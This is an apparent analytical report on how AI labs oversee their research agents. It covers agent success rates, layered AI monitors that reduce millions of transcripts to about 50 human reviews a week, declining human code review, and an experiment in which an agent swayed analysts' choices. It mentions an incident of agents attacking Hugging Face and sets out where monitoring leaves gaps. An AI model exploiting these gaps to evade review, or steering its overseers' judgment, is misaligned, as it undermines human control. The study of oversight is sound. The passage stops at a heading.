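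OpenAI estimates that from March to October, the share of tasks agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work of four to eight hours. The September report used a different measure. According to Spider's Web's *Wyrabia trzy dniówki w osiem godzin. Oto nowy zautomatyzowany stażysta OpenAI* (2026), more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before that report needed at least one human intervention.

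That intervention rate leaves out the tasks that failed, so it makes agents look more independent than they are. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks and succeed at 60, including 33 in which a person stepped in. People intervened in 55% of the successes, so the agents completed the other 45% alone, but those 27 tasks are only 27% of what they attempted. OpenAI also cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. The rates understate the agents' progress if staff now delegate harder work, and overstate it if staff have learned to avoid tasks the agents do badly.

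Performance varies widely by type of work. Agents succeeded unaided in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 72% of technical questions, but in only 35% of attempts to launch a training run. Their success rate was 29% for building environments to train or evaluate models and 25% for writing code to run models for users. The low figure for environments matters especially because the scoring program in the example is part of such an environment, and a mistake there can train a bad habit into the next model. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

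All these rates depend on somebody noticing when an agent fails. Anthropic counts a coding session as a success if Claude, acting as judge, finds that the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also says its staff have been correcting or taking over from Claude less and less often for a year. This trend could result from better agents or from staff no longer checking closely. A lab could distinguish these explanations by also counting the errors that surfaced after its staff accepted the work.

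### What the staff do now

Anthropic's engineers now mostly direct Claude and review the code it writes. One employee said in May that they had not written any code for about five months. People supply the goal, and Claude increasingly works out how to reach it.

Claude sessions spend 80% of their time waiting for human input, according to a figure that Pistillo and colleagues take from Anthropic's October study of its own employment. Engineers may be thinking carefully before they answer an agent, which would suggest that oversight is working, or they may have more sessions open than they can attend to, which would suggest overload. A figure for how long people actively spend on each answer would be more useful than the idle time.

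People still set most of the direction. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's agents were still rarely used for high-level planning and that people set priorities, assess results and decide whether to develop or deploy a system. In the November report, OpenAI's staff credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. According to iXBT, researchers in safety and in post-training, the later stages of training that shape a model's behaviour, attributed all the main ideas to people. Some researchers in pre-training, the first and largest stage, had developed solutions together with the company's coding agent Codex, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. These accounts rely on people's recollections of who thought of what, and those people have an obvious stake in who gets the credit.

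Anthropic has tested direction-setting more directly. In one project, its agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success meant closing the gap between what the weak model could do and what the strong model could do after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the rubric that defined success. The result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic deploys.

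In another test, Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had chosen badly and taken a detour, and showed Claude only the work up to that point. A separate Claude, which could see how each session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's next step to the researcher's in 64% of cases. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude might make a useful second opinion for a researcher who is stuck, but the test gives little reason to let it choose alone, since nobody knows at the time whether the researcher is choosing well.

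Agents may also affect how many people a lab thinks it needs. OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. The question was hypothetical, but a team that gave up that many people would lose many of those able to check its agents. So far OpenAI has put more human effort into safety. Documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, through new hires and researchers who moved from other areas. It grew fastest after the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The 77% figure covers safety research, not the daily review of what agents produce.

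Staff also ask one another for help less often. Traffic has fallen on an internal channel where OpenAI's researchers used to seek help with technical problems, and one team has closed its staffed support sessions, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. An Anthropic employee said that small favours between colleagues created "mutual awareness", and that this disappears when people ask Claude instead. A colleague who helps to fix a broken script sees what the other person is building and may ask why, though no lab counts such conversations as oversight.

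## How labs monitor and review their agents

The checks that labs count as oversight now rely mostly on AI. At Anthropic, one monitor screens each action before an agent carries it out, an automated reviewer reads proposed code before it enters the shared codebase, and a second monitor reads transcripts afterwards. Other AI systems filter and summarise what the second monitor flags, and people read the few remaining cases. OpenAI also uses monitors to read its coding agents' transcripts and escalate some of them for review.

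The monitors look for harmful or suspicious behaviour, while the code reviewer looks for bugs and security flaws. In the example of the slow scoring program, an agent that picked the wrong tests by mistake would leave nothing suspicious in its transcript, so only the code reviewer would have much chance of catching the error.

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 also lists informal monitoring, in which staff notice odd behaviour during their ordinary work with Claude. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code*, reports a talk by Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Cherny said that in most Claude Code sessions another Claude writes the prompts. There may be nobody following those sessions as they run, so informal monitoring probably reaches only a minority of Claude Code sessions.

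### Automated review before merging

Cherny said in June that Anthropic was addressing its code review bottleneck with a team of Claude instances that have different personas and review pull requests together, using a lot of computing power. Claude does much of the review, but a person still approves each change.

Anthropic has published one test of how well automated review works. The company re-examined the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot service, and found that an automated Claude review of every code change would have caught roughly a third of them before release.

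These bugs had all got past whatever checks Anthropic used at the time, so the test shows that the automated reviewer can catch bugs that those checks missed. It doesn't show how well the reviewer would do in place of people. Suppose human reviewers catch 70 of every 100 bugs and the other 30 cause incidents. An automated reviewer that finds 10 of those 30 raises the total to 80, as long as people keep reviewing. On its own, it might catch anywhere from 10 to 80, because the test left out the 70 bugs that people had already caught.

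The test also differs from AI research. It covered bugs that had caused visible problems in a product, whereas a badly chosen sample of tests in a training environment might never cause an incident that anyone could trace to it. Anthropic presents the bugs as mistakes by its engineers, so the test doesn't show how well a Claude reviewer does on code that Claude wrote. Anthropic also doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer raised, and engineers will probably stop reading its comments if there are too many.

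Cherny claimed that the team of Claudes catches "pretty much every bug", which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's retrospective test, where the tool caught a third of the bugs. The team may be better than that tool, and the bugs in the test had already slipped past skilled engineers, so they were presumably harder to catch than average. But Anthropic's figure came from a count, while Cherny made his claim in conversation, and Lichtenberg was sceptical of it too.

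### From 100 million transcripts to 50

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's first monitor checks every agent action before execution, usually within seconds. In August 2026, the monitor screened more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. That comes to at least 21,000 blocked actions.

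The second monitor reviews completed activity and can look for behaviour that develops slowly or across several agents. It flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases go to human reviewers.

| Step at Anthropic | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor that screens actions | over 1 billion decisions in August | about 21,000 blocked |
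| Monitor that reads transcripts | 50 to 100 million transcripts a week | about 100,000 flagged |
| AI filters and summaries | about 100,000 flagged transcripts a week | about 50 passed to people |

Anthropic did not report the total number of transcripts, but Pistillo and colleagues worked it out from the company's statement that the monitor flags one to two transcripts in every thousand. At that rate, 100,000 flags correspond to 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. Fifty readings are therefore 0.0001% to 0.00005% of the total, or one transcript in every one to two million.

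The three inputs, all from Anthropic's September paper, are rounded, so the result is accurate only to within a factor of a few. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which Pistillo and colleagues cite, also puts human reviews on the order of 50 a week. The figures cover only the company's most-used internal platform. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that at the end of August the company extended its transcript monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

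A rough calculation suggests that most of these transcripts are short. The 30,000 agents running on the platform at any one time work about 5 million agent-hours a week, which is three to six minutes for each of the 50 to 100 million transcripts. A billion decisions a month is about two to five per transcript. Agents that can work for hours are unlikely to produce such short sessions on their own, so many of the transcripts probably come from agents that other agents started to do a small part of a larger job. If so, a person who reads one transcript may see only a fragment of a piece of research, and 50 readings a week cover even less of the work than they seem to.

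OpenAI's escalation rate appears to be ten to 200 times Anthropic's. Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's March 2026 publication, *How We Monitor Internal Coding Agents for Misalignment*, that between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding transcripts (one in 100,000 to one in 10,000) were escalated for review. They give a single figure for both companies, "less than 0.01%", which is correct but doesn't show this difference.

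The difference doesn't mean that OpenAI's staff read more. The companies may divide agents' work into transcripts differently, and OpenAI's figure is five months older. If OpenAI's agents had produced a million transcripts a week, its rate would have meant 10 to 100 escalations, about as many as Anthropic's reviewers handle. A review rate also falls when agents produce more and people read the same amount.

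Transcript reviews may come too late to prevent damage. OpenAI's monitors reportedly review a conversation within 30 minutes of its end. At Anthropic, people almost always review a case within a week of the transcript, and within a few days when a model is newly in use. By then the lab may have merged the agent's code or used it in a training run, so the reviewer may have to find and undo any damage.

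### What a review rate can show

Human review of one transcript in a million can still provide oversight, because the monitors select transcripts in which something looks wrong. Suppose 1,000 of 100 million transcripts in a week contain a serious problem. If people read 50 a week at random, they would find a serious problem about once every 38 years. If the monitors and filters ranked the cases perfectly, all 50 would contain one.

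Even in the perfect case, selection would leave another 950 problems unread, and readers couldn't tell from the 50 transcripts how many there were. They could in principle estimate the number from a random sample, but serious problems are probably too rare for this to be practical. If readers find nothing in *n* random transcripts, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. To show that fewer than one transcript in 100,000 contains a serious problem, they would have to read 300,000 without finding one, which would take 115 years at 50 a week.

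What a lab needs to know is how likely a serious problem is to get all the way through the chain to a person who recognises it. That probability is a product of four numbers:

chance of detection = coverage × flagging × filtering × recognition.

Coverage is the chance that a monitor reads the transcript. Flagging is the chance that it then marks the problem, filtering is the chance that the automated steps pass the flag on, and recognition is the chance that the human reader understands what has happened. With invented values of 95%, 80%, 50% and 90%, the four steps together catch 34% of problems. Raising coverage to 100% would increase that to only 36%, while raising filtering to 90% would increase it to 62%.

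The labs publish most about coverage, the first of these numbers. Anthropic monitors all actions on its main platform, and OpenAI monitors its frontier models in "most" settings. Much less is known about the later steps. In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledges that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summaries and the human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. Yet the summaries and filters together reduce 100,000 flags to 50.

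Anthropic revised its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses its model Mythos Preview, three days after publication to clarify that its stress tests had covered only one key component of the monitoring system. In the same assessment, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It judged that these errors posed no significant risk with a model of that ability, but that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. Anthropic's agents have become more capable since then, so that warning now applies to its current practice.

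Monitors also have gaps, since they can miss bad behaviour or fail to cover some of what agents do.

In September Anthropic proposed that labs report how much agent activity they monitor, how long review takes and how often monitors flag something, according to Engadget. These figures would be useful from every lab, but none of them measures what share of problems the lab catches. If the share of flagged transcripts fell by half, the agents might be behaving better or the monitor might be missing more. To tell which, the lab has to test its monitoring and review on a known number of problems.

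### How much people could read

Reading 50 transcripts a week at an hour each would take 50 hours, a little more than one full-time job. A company of Anthropic's size could read ten times as many with a dozen or so people. Reading all 100,000 flagged transcripts at 15 minutes each would take 25,000 hours a week, or 625 full-time readers. The lab could not hire enough people to review every transcript, since even 50 million a week would require more than 300,000 readers at the same speed.

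The labs therefore must use AI to select cases, but they can choose how many cases people read. Chan and colleagues' distinction between the oversight a lab achieves and the oversight it could achieve applies to this choice. Whether reading 500 cases would be worth the extra salaries depends on what the other 450 contain, which Anthropic could find out by having people read them for a few weeks.

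During an incident, reviewers would rely on filters to put the right cases first, and the danger is that the filters rank cases badly, which nobody has tested much. Pistillo and colleagues warn that if an incident set off 5,000 flags and people could read only 50 transcripts a week, clearing the backlog could take years, though they concede that reviewers could probably read faster during an incident. But the same reviewers already face 100,000 flags in an ordinary week and never clear them.

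A single project can produce far more text than people can read. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run ran to 130 billion tokens, or roughly 100 billion words, over 88 hours. At 240 words a minute, about 77,000 people would have had to read without a break to keep up. A program could check the resulting proof, but with most research the lab has to trust a summary.

AI safety researchers have long studied a related problem called scalable oversight, which is how to supervise systems whose work is too advanced for people to judge. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of agents' output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before any of it is too advanced for an expert to follow. The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI support this argument, since an experienced engineer could probably understand most of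 the 50 to 100 million transcripts, but nobody has time to read them all.

### Management by exception

AI labs are adopting management by exception for research and engineering, which means that managers leave routine work alone and step in only when something unusual comes up. Factories have long worked this way, with an instrument checking each part against a tolerance and a supervisor looking at the parts that fail.

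Bodkin and colleagues describe Cherny's 2026 post *Steps of AI Adoption*. At step 3, development is automated, people manage only the exceptions, and the safeguards are automatic reviews and controls on the agents' inputs. At step 4, which Cherny calls "AI-native", Claude starts most of the agents. Hundreds or thousands run at a time, while a person sets the intent and watches for exceptions. Cherny wrote that Anthropic was at step 3 and "pushing toward 4".

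One argument for letting agents work without approval of each detail is how much they can get done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Reading each fix carefully for half an hour would have added over 400 hours, or about ten working weeks. That is far less than four years, but a busy team might have left the errors alone if the work had required that much review.

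Anthropic can also argue that having people read the code adds less than it used to. By mid-2026, many of its staff thought Claude's code was about as good as human code, and the company expected it to be better within a year. The automated reviewer finds some bugs that engineers missed, and other Claude routines continually tidy the codebase and scan it for security holes. An engineer who reads every change might spend most of her day checking code that turns out to be fine, and would have less time for the few changes that matter.

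This argument is reasonable for ordinary software, where faults tend to surface eventually and a team can fix them. It is weaker for AI R&D because management by exception catches only what the lab's systems flag as exceptional. The faulty change to the scoring program looks unremarkable at every step, so no person examines it. Bodkin and colleagues point out that such flaws can carry over into a trained model, where they are expensive to remove because the lab has to retrain it, and may be impossible to detect.

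Factory engineers set the tolerance and know what a good part looks like, whereas in a lab an AI model largely determines which transcripts count as unusual. People have to know the work well enough to tell whether the model's selections are sensible. One of Cherny's own examples, the rewrite of Bun, shows how much that knowledge matters. Jared Sumner used Claude agents to rewrite Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, in another programming language in six days. Cherny estimated that a team of people would have needed about a year. But Sumner had created Bun, and Lichtenberg notes that nobody was better placed to supervise the job. An engineer who had inherited the project from agents would have had much less knowledge of it to judge their work by.

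Bodkin and colleagues object that none of the safeguards at step 3 requires documentation that people can understand, and that neither step includes a check that people understand the work. They also call approval without comprehension meaningless, which is too strong for some decisions. An executive who knows nothing about the code can still sensibly refuse a training run because it costs too much or because the safety tests are unfinished. But such approval does little to catch errors in the work itself.

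### What staff say about reading the work

Review rates and adoption stages do not measure how much engineers read of the agent work they personally direct. Most of the public evidence on this is remarks by individual employees.

Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in 2026 that human researchers were losing "the ability and the will" to take real ownership of research that models drive. He said people throughout the company increasingly depended on the models even to see what was going on, and that he barely looked at raw code any more. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, said staff had no real choice but to have a second instance of the model Astra read the first one's output. He described this as recent and thought people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

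In June, Anthropic quoted an employee who described feeling superfluous on days when everything works. On days when everything breaks, the employee doesn't understand why and realises "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This admission is more worrying than Selsam's, because somebody who doesn't read code might still understand a project through its tests and results, but this employee had lost track of the project and found out only when it failed.

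Cherny was more cheerful about much the same situation. On the morning of his talk he had been managing a few hundred agents, and on some days he manages thousands or tens of thousands. He often wakes up to pull requests that Claude thought of, tested and illustrated with screenshots overnight. If he divided an eight-hour day equally among 300 agents, he would have 96 seconds for each. He also said that the speed of AI's self-improvement worried him. New engineers had told him they talk to Claude so much that they hardly meet the rest of the team, and Anthropic now encourages engineers to program in pairs with a colleague as well as with Claude. That should also help with oversight, because it gives at least one other person a reason to know what the code does.

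These accounts come from a handful of people, and others chose which ones to quote. Bodkin and colleagues cite Selsam and roon to support a proposal to audit how well staff understand their work, and Anthropic picked its employees' remarks for an essay on how fast AI is changing the company. Still, none of the speakers had an obvious reason to exaggerate how little they read, and the remarks don't make their employers look careful. They are good evidence that some researchers at both labs have stopped reading much of what their agents produce, but not of how common this is. Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff on how much more they produce with AI, and it could just as easily ask them how many changes they approved last week without reading them in full.

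## Field studies of human code review

Labs don't publish data on how closely their staff read the code they approve. The nearest evidence comes from open-source projects and ordinary companies, where researchers have counted reviews and comments or asked developers how they review code.

### Comments per line in open-source AI projects

In the paper that proposes comprehension audits, Bodkin and colleagues also studied pull requests in 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations, 179 of them AI developers. They compared the nine months to June 2026 with the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use. They counted a pull request as reviewed if a person other than its author gave it a formal review within eight weeks.

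People reviewed about 80% of the changes with no detected AI use, roughly the same share as in early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That comparison counts every pull request equally, so the busiest repositories dominate it. Weighting repositories by their number of regular contributors removed the gap, with both rates at 78% in June 2026, so a minority of high-volume projects probably accounts for it.

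Accounts that submit changes in bulk get much less review. The study found 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, and by 2026 people were reviewing under 30% of their changes. Much of the fall from about 50% in early 2024 seems to come from new repositories entering the sample. In the 332 repositories that were active throughout, the rate was still 44% in June 2026. But bulk accounts grew from 5% of merged changes to 15%, so the least reviewed group now makes up more of the total. (The researchers defined these accounts by volume alone and don't know how many of them run on AI.)

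The study's main finding is that reviewers left fewer comments over time. By June 2026, they were leaving 1.44 comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes and 1.82 on other changes, or 36% and 46% of the early-2024 rate. Bodkin and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign that reviewers had become less attentive.

The rate of comments per line would have fallen about as far if reviewers had kept writing the same number of comments. The median regular contributor submitted 2.83 times as much code as in early 2024, so the same number of comments would give a rate of 1/2.83, or about 35% of what it was. The same calculation gives 33% for contributors with detected AI use, who submitted 3.02 times as much code, and 43% for the others. The observed rates are slightly higher than these.

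This calculation is rough because it applies the median contributor's growth to totals for all contributors. The study's monthly figures allow a more direct calculation that excludes the bulk accounts.

| Reviewed pull requests | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI-assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments per pull request | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Lines per pull request | 366 | 603 | 772 |
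| Comments per thousand lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |

Comments per pull request fell by about a quarter, from 1.45, but most of the decline in comments per line comes from longer pull requests. If comments per pull request had stayed at 1.45, the added length alone would have cut comments per line to 61% of the old level for changes without detected AI and 47% for AI-assisted ones. Contributors also open more pull requests than before, so each contributor still receives about as many comments even though each pull request receives fewer.

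The evidence therefore suggests that reviewers give each contributor about as much attention as they always did, but that this attention now has to cover nearly three times as much code. For oversight, this may be almost as bad as if reviewers had stopped paying attention. If a thousand lines of new code contain as many mistakes as they used to, the need for review has nearly tripled while the amount of review has barely changed.

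It is unknown whether they hold as many. Some of the extra lines may be padding, and the study's line counts include generated files, which nobody normally reads. Comments are also an imperfect measure of attention, because a careful reader who finds nothing wrong may leave none, and an automated reviewer may already have raised the obvious points.

The comparison between AI-assisted and other changes is weaker than the comparison over time. The researchers detected AI use from traces such as a coding tool's signature in the commit record, and found it in 17% of pull requests by the second quarter of 2026. Some tools leave no trace by default, so the "no AI detected" group must contain a lot of AI-written code. That may be why the two groups get almost exactly the same number of comments per pull request.

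### A company that doubled its output

Detection is less of a problem inside a company that keeps its own records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of a mid-sized business software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

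The company reached its target in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09, and by then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. AI accounts for only part of the rise. The researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting the tools with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months. They cautiously estimate that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46.

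Because the company also had more active developers, its total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share that somebody approved without writing anything stayed near 50%. Automated review covered about 19% of pull requests at the start and 84% at the end.

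Percentages hide how much the amounts changed. The next table converts them into approximate numbers, starting from 100 pull requests in early 2025.

| What human reviewers did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No review by a second person | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers as a group commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, but the number of reviewers grew by half, so each commented on about as many as before. He and colleagues report that the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. In the open-source data, too, the amount of code multiplied while the amount each person commented hardly changed. At the company, nearly all the extra work was approved without comment or went through with no second person involved.

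The company's target may have contributed to this, because it counted merged pull requests and so gave everyone a reason to approve quickly. Late in the period, the company also began to route some changes through AI review and automatic approval. The careful comparison between developers covers only their output. The review figures are a single trend at one company, which isn't enough to separate the effect of AI from that of the target.

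Reviewers were no more lenient with AI-written changes than with others. AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than other changes of the same size and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) likewise found that reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of discussion over AI-generated code, although He and colleagues found no increase in rounds. The same paper found that developers adopted only 16.6% of the suggestions made by AI reviewers, a significantly lower rate than for human suggestions. An automated review that covers 84% of changes may therefore have less effect than the human review it replaces.

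### What flat revert rates can show

The share of pull requests that revert an earlier change fell slightly. One would expect it to rise if less human review let more bad code through. The merge rate stayed "essentially flat", in the researchers' words.

The merge rate fell from 91% to 85% while volume tripled, so roughly five times as many pull requests failed to merge. Reviewers may have rejected more poor work, or developers may have abandoned more low-effort attempts, but the data don't show which.

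The revert rate is better evidence, but it counts only faults that somebody notices and fixes by undoing the whole change. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall, but the researchers could not tell whether the fixes addressed old faults or new ones. Developers opened more bug fixes in the week after merging an AI-written change, but they also opened more new features, by nearly the same margin. This suggests that developers were busier rather than that the code was worse.

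An average revert rate can also hide a bad agent among good ones. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five coding agents in open-source projects and found that the odds of a revert ranged from half to 1.31 times the baseline, although the agents also made changes of different sizes. If a company switched agents midway, its revert rate could stay flat for reasons unrelated to review.

He and colleagues claim only that quality did not drop suddenly, which the data support. The same finding would be less reassuring at an AI lab. Customers complain when business software breaks, but a scoring program that runs the wrong sample of tests keeps working, so nobody would think to revert it.

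### What developers check and what they skip

Counts of reviews and comments don't include the reading a developer does before opening a pull request. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) asked 17 experienced developers how they oversee their agents. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also work.

They put in much of their effort before the agent wrote any code. They set limits, such as a list of things it must never delete, agreed a plan with it, and cut large jobs into pieces small enough to test separately. They rarely watched an agent while it worked, perhaps partly because the pieces were small and it finished quickly. When an agent went wrong midway, some found it easier to stop and start again than to correct it.

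Developers did most of their checking after the agents had written the code, and how closely they checked depended on what the code was for. One developer read and approved every line of code that had to fit into a larger system, because colleagues would rely on the developer's knowledge of it in meetings. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Developers found agent-written code slow to read because they hadn't written it themselves. After each correction, they had to read it all again, since the agent might have changed something else.

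To save time, they relied on four rules of thumb:

- If the plan is good, the agent probably followed it.
- If the tests pass, the code is correct.
- A quick look at the summary, the list of changed files or a diagram will reveal any serious problem.
- In an unfamiliar area, it is reasonable to trust the agent, especially if a second agent agrees.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these as necessary adaptations to systems that produce too much to read. That is fair for many tasks, and a developer who follows the second rule with well-designed tests may catch more errors than one who skims the code. But the faulty change to the scoring program would satisfy all four rules, because the plan to run a sample is sensible, the program passes its own tests, the summary looks right, and a second agent might well agree.

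One participant had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language the developer hadn't known a month earlier. The developer had reviewed every line and thought the lines "looked legit". A company's records might not include this review, and if they did, it would appear as thorough reading.

The interviews date from July and August 2025, when developers gave agents fairly small tasks. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) provides more recent evidence from a survey and from interviews with 24 developers with heavy review loads at a large multinational. The interviewees said AI had made review more burdensome and shallower. They also thought AI review improved quality and speed, but survey respondents who used it had no less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. The tools may not help enough, or the most overloaded developers may be the most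 likely to adopt them.

### Where the studies disagree

The studies conflict most clearly on how many changes a second person reviews. The share stayed near 80% in the open-source projects but fell by 21 percentage points at the company. The company was much further along in adopting AI, which wrote 90% of its pull requests, and it deliberately routed work around human reviewers. Many of the open-source projects may not have faced that choice yet.

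Other open-source studies found far lower rates of review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that in popular repositories, 61% of pull requests written by agents had no recorded review, and people took part in reviewing only about 16%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests written by people with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Some maintainers read changes without leaving a record, so these studies may undercount reviews. Bodkin and colleagues chose prominent AI developers, whose projects probably have more paid staff and stricter rules about merging. Their 80% figure is therefore a poor guide to open source in general, though it may be closer to the rate at a well-staffed lab.

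Developers' accounts of checking agents' code carefully conflict less than they seem to with records full of silent approvals, because the interviews mostly concern developers checking their own agents' work, while the records cover only what a second person did later. A silent approval might follow a careful reading by the developer who directed the agent, or only a glance from each person. No study has matched the developer's reading of a change with the second person's.

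### From these developers to the labs

AI labs resemble the company more than the open-source projects. Like the company, Anthropic has AI write nearly all its code and relies on automated review to keep up.

Labs are under more strain in at least one respect, the amount of agent output each researcher has to check. The company's developers used an average of $856 worth of Claude Code in April 2026, whereas the median OpenAI researcher used nearly three times that much agent work every day in October. The figures come from different tools and dates, but even a large error would leave lab researchers with many times more to check.

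Labs also have advantages that the company lacked. They can afford more reviewers and have the best models to help them, and their staff have thought harder than most about how AI goes wrong. None of the studies tests how much difference these advantages make. Open-source code from AI developers is relevant because it is code for AI research, but Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that it differs from the proprietary work inside the leading labs. The code that trains a frontier model is also what a lab is least likely to publish.

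The finding most likely to carry over to AI labs is that when the number of changes doubles, people still comment on about the same number. This was true at the company, and something close to it was true in the open-source projects, despite their very different rules and incentives. At Anthropic, a person still approves each change. By that standard, the 146 changes in the table that were approved without comment would count as reviewed by a human, and only the 99 that no second person looked at might fall short.

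## Experiments on judging and approving agents' work

When somebody approves a change without comment, the record doesn't show whether they thought about it. Experiments can provide better evidence, because the researchers control what the agent recommends and can count how often people follow it. Other experiments test whether agents judge research well enough to take over from people.

### Analysts with a slanted agent

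For *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic ran the experiment closest to a researcher's daily work with an agent. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, it involved 61 analysts with experience in causal inference, the use of data to work out what causes what. Fifty of them worked with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and 11 chose to work without an agent. Each had to recommend whether a fictional farmers' cooperative should expand or end a programme that gave its members farming advice.

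To reach a recommendation, the analysts made four choices of method, each between two reasonable options, such as measuring productivity by harvest per hectare or by harvest per unit of cost. According to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*, a secret coin flip decided which option the agent would argue for. The agent was not allowed to mislead the analyst and had to change its position if the evidence contradicted it.

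The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. The study had no randomly assigned group without AI, but a coin flip decided which option the agent argued for. An agent with no influence would therefore match the analyst's choice 50% of the time, even if every analyst preferred the same option. On average, analysts chose an option 86% of the time when the agent argued for it and 14% of the time when the agent argued against it, so the coin flip determined about 72% of the choices.

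Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the match rate for each choice, from which the last column follows.

| Choice of method | Analysts who took the agent's option | Difference the agent's position made |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | 92% | 84 points |
| How to weight the data | 90% | 80 points |
| How to compare results | 82% | 64 points |
| Which farms to include | 81% | 62 points |

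Some analysts had stated a preference before the agent made its case. They switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed. Averaged across the two cases, they chose the agent's option about 77% of the time, so those who had stated no preference must have chosen it more than 86% of the time. Writing down a choice before asking the agent might therefore preserve some independence, but the analysts who stated a preference may have been more certain to begin with.

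Few of the analysts seem to have noticed how much the agent influenced them. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% used at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% said where the arguments came from. About half (52%) thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's, but Obozrevatel reports that the agent had influenced this group about as much as it had influenced the rest. The analysts kept formal authority, the right to decide, but much of the real authority over method passed to the agent.

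An older experiment with estate agents, recounted in The Transmitter, found the same lack of awareness without any AI. Researchers gave the estate agents listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but their valuations stayed as close to those prices as students' valuations did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the estate agents largely denied it. A lab would therefore learn little by asking its engineers whether they had reached their judgments independently.

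The 86% figure measures influence, not error. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* fairly objects that someone who follows a convincing argument for a sound method hasn't given up thinking independently. The analysts with an agent may also have done better work. Three of those 50 made serious methodological errors, compared with six of the 11 who worked alone, and the median time was 65 minutes with an agent and 90 without. Those who worked alone had chosen to do so and had less experience on average, so the study can't show that the agent caused the difference. But a lab that valued independence above all might get worse research.

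The agent had less effect on the final recommendation. When it favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative. The researchers attribute the smaller effect to the fact that analysts could by then compare their calculated results with a set threshold. The effect is also statistically uncertain. TecnoAndroid gives a one-sided p-value of 0.037 without adjustments and 0.069 in the study's main model, which adjusts for participants' characteristics. A two-sided test would roughly double both, putting them above the usual 0.05 cutoff.

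A fixed threshold protects a decision only if the numbers compared with it are sound, and the agent had helped choose the methods that produced them. When a lab's leaders decide whether a training run has met its targets, they could likewise apply the agreed threshold strictly to a result that depends on several choices an agent talked an engineer into.

### When the suggestion is wrong

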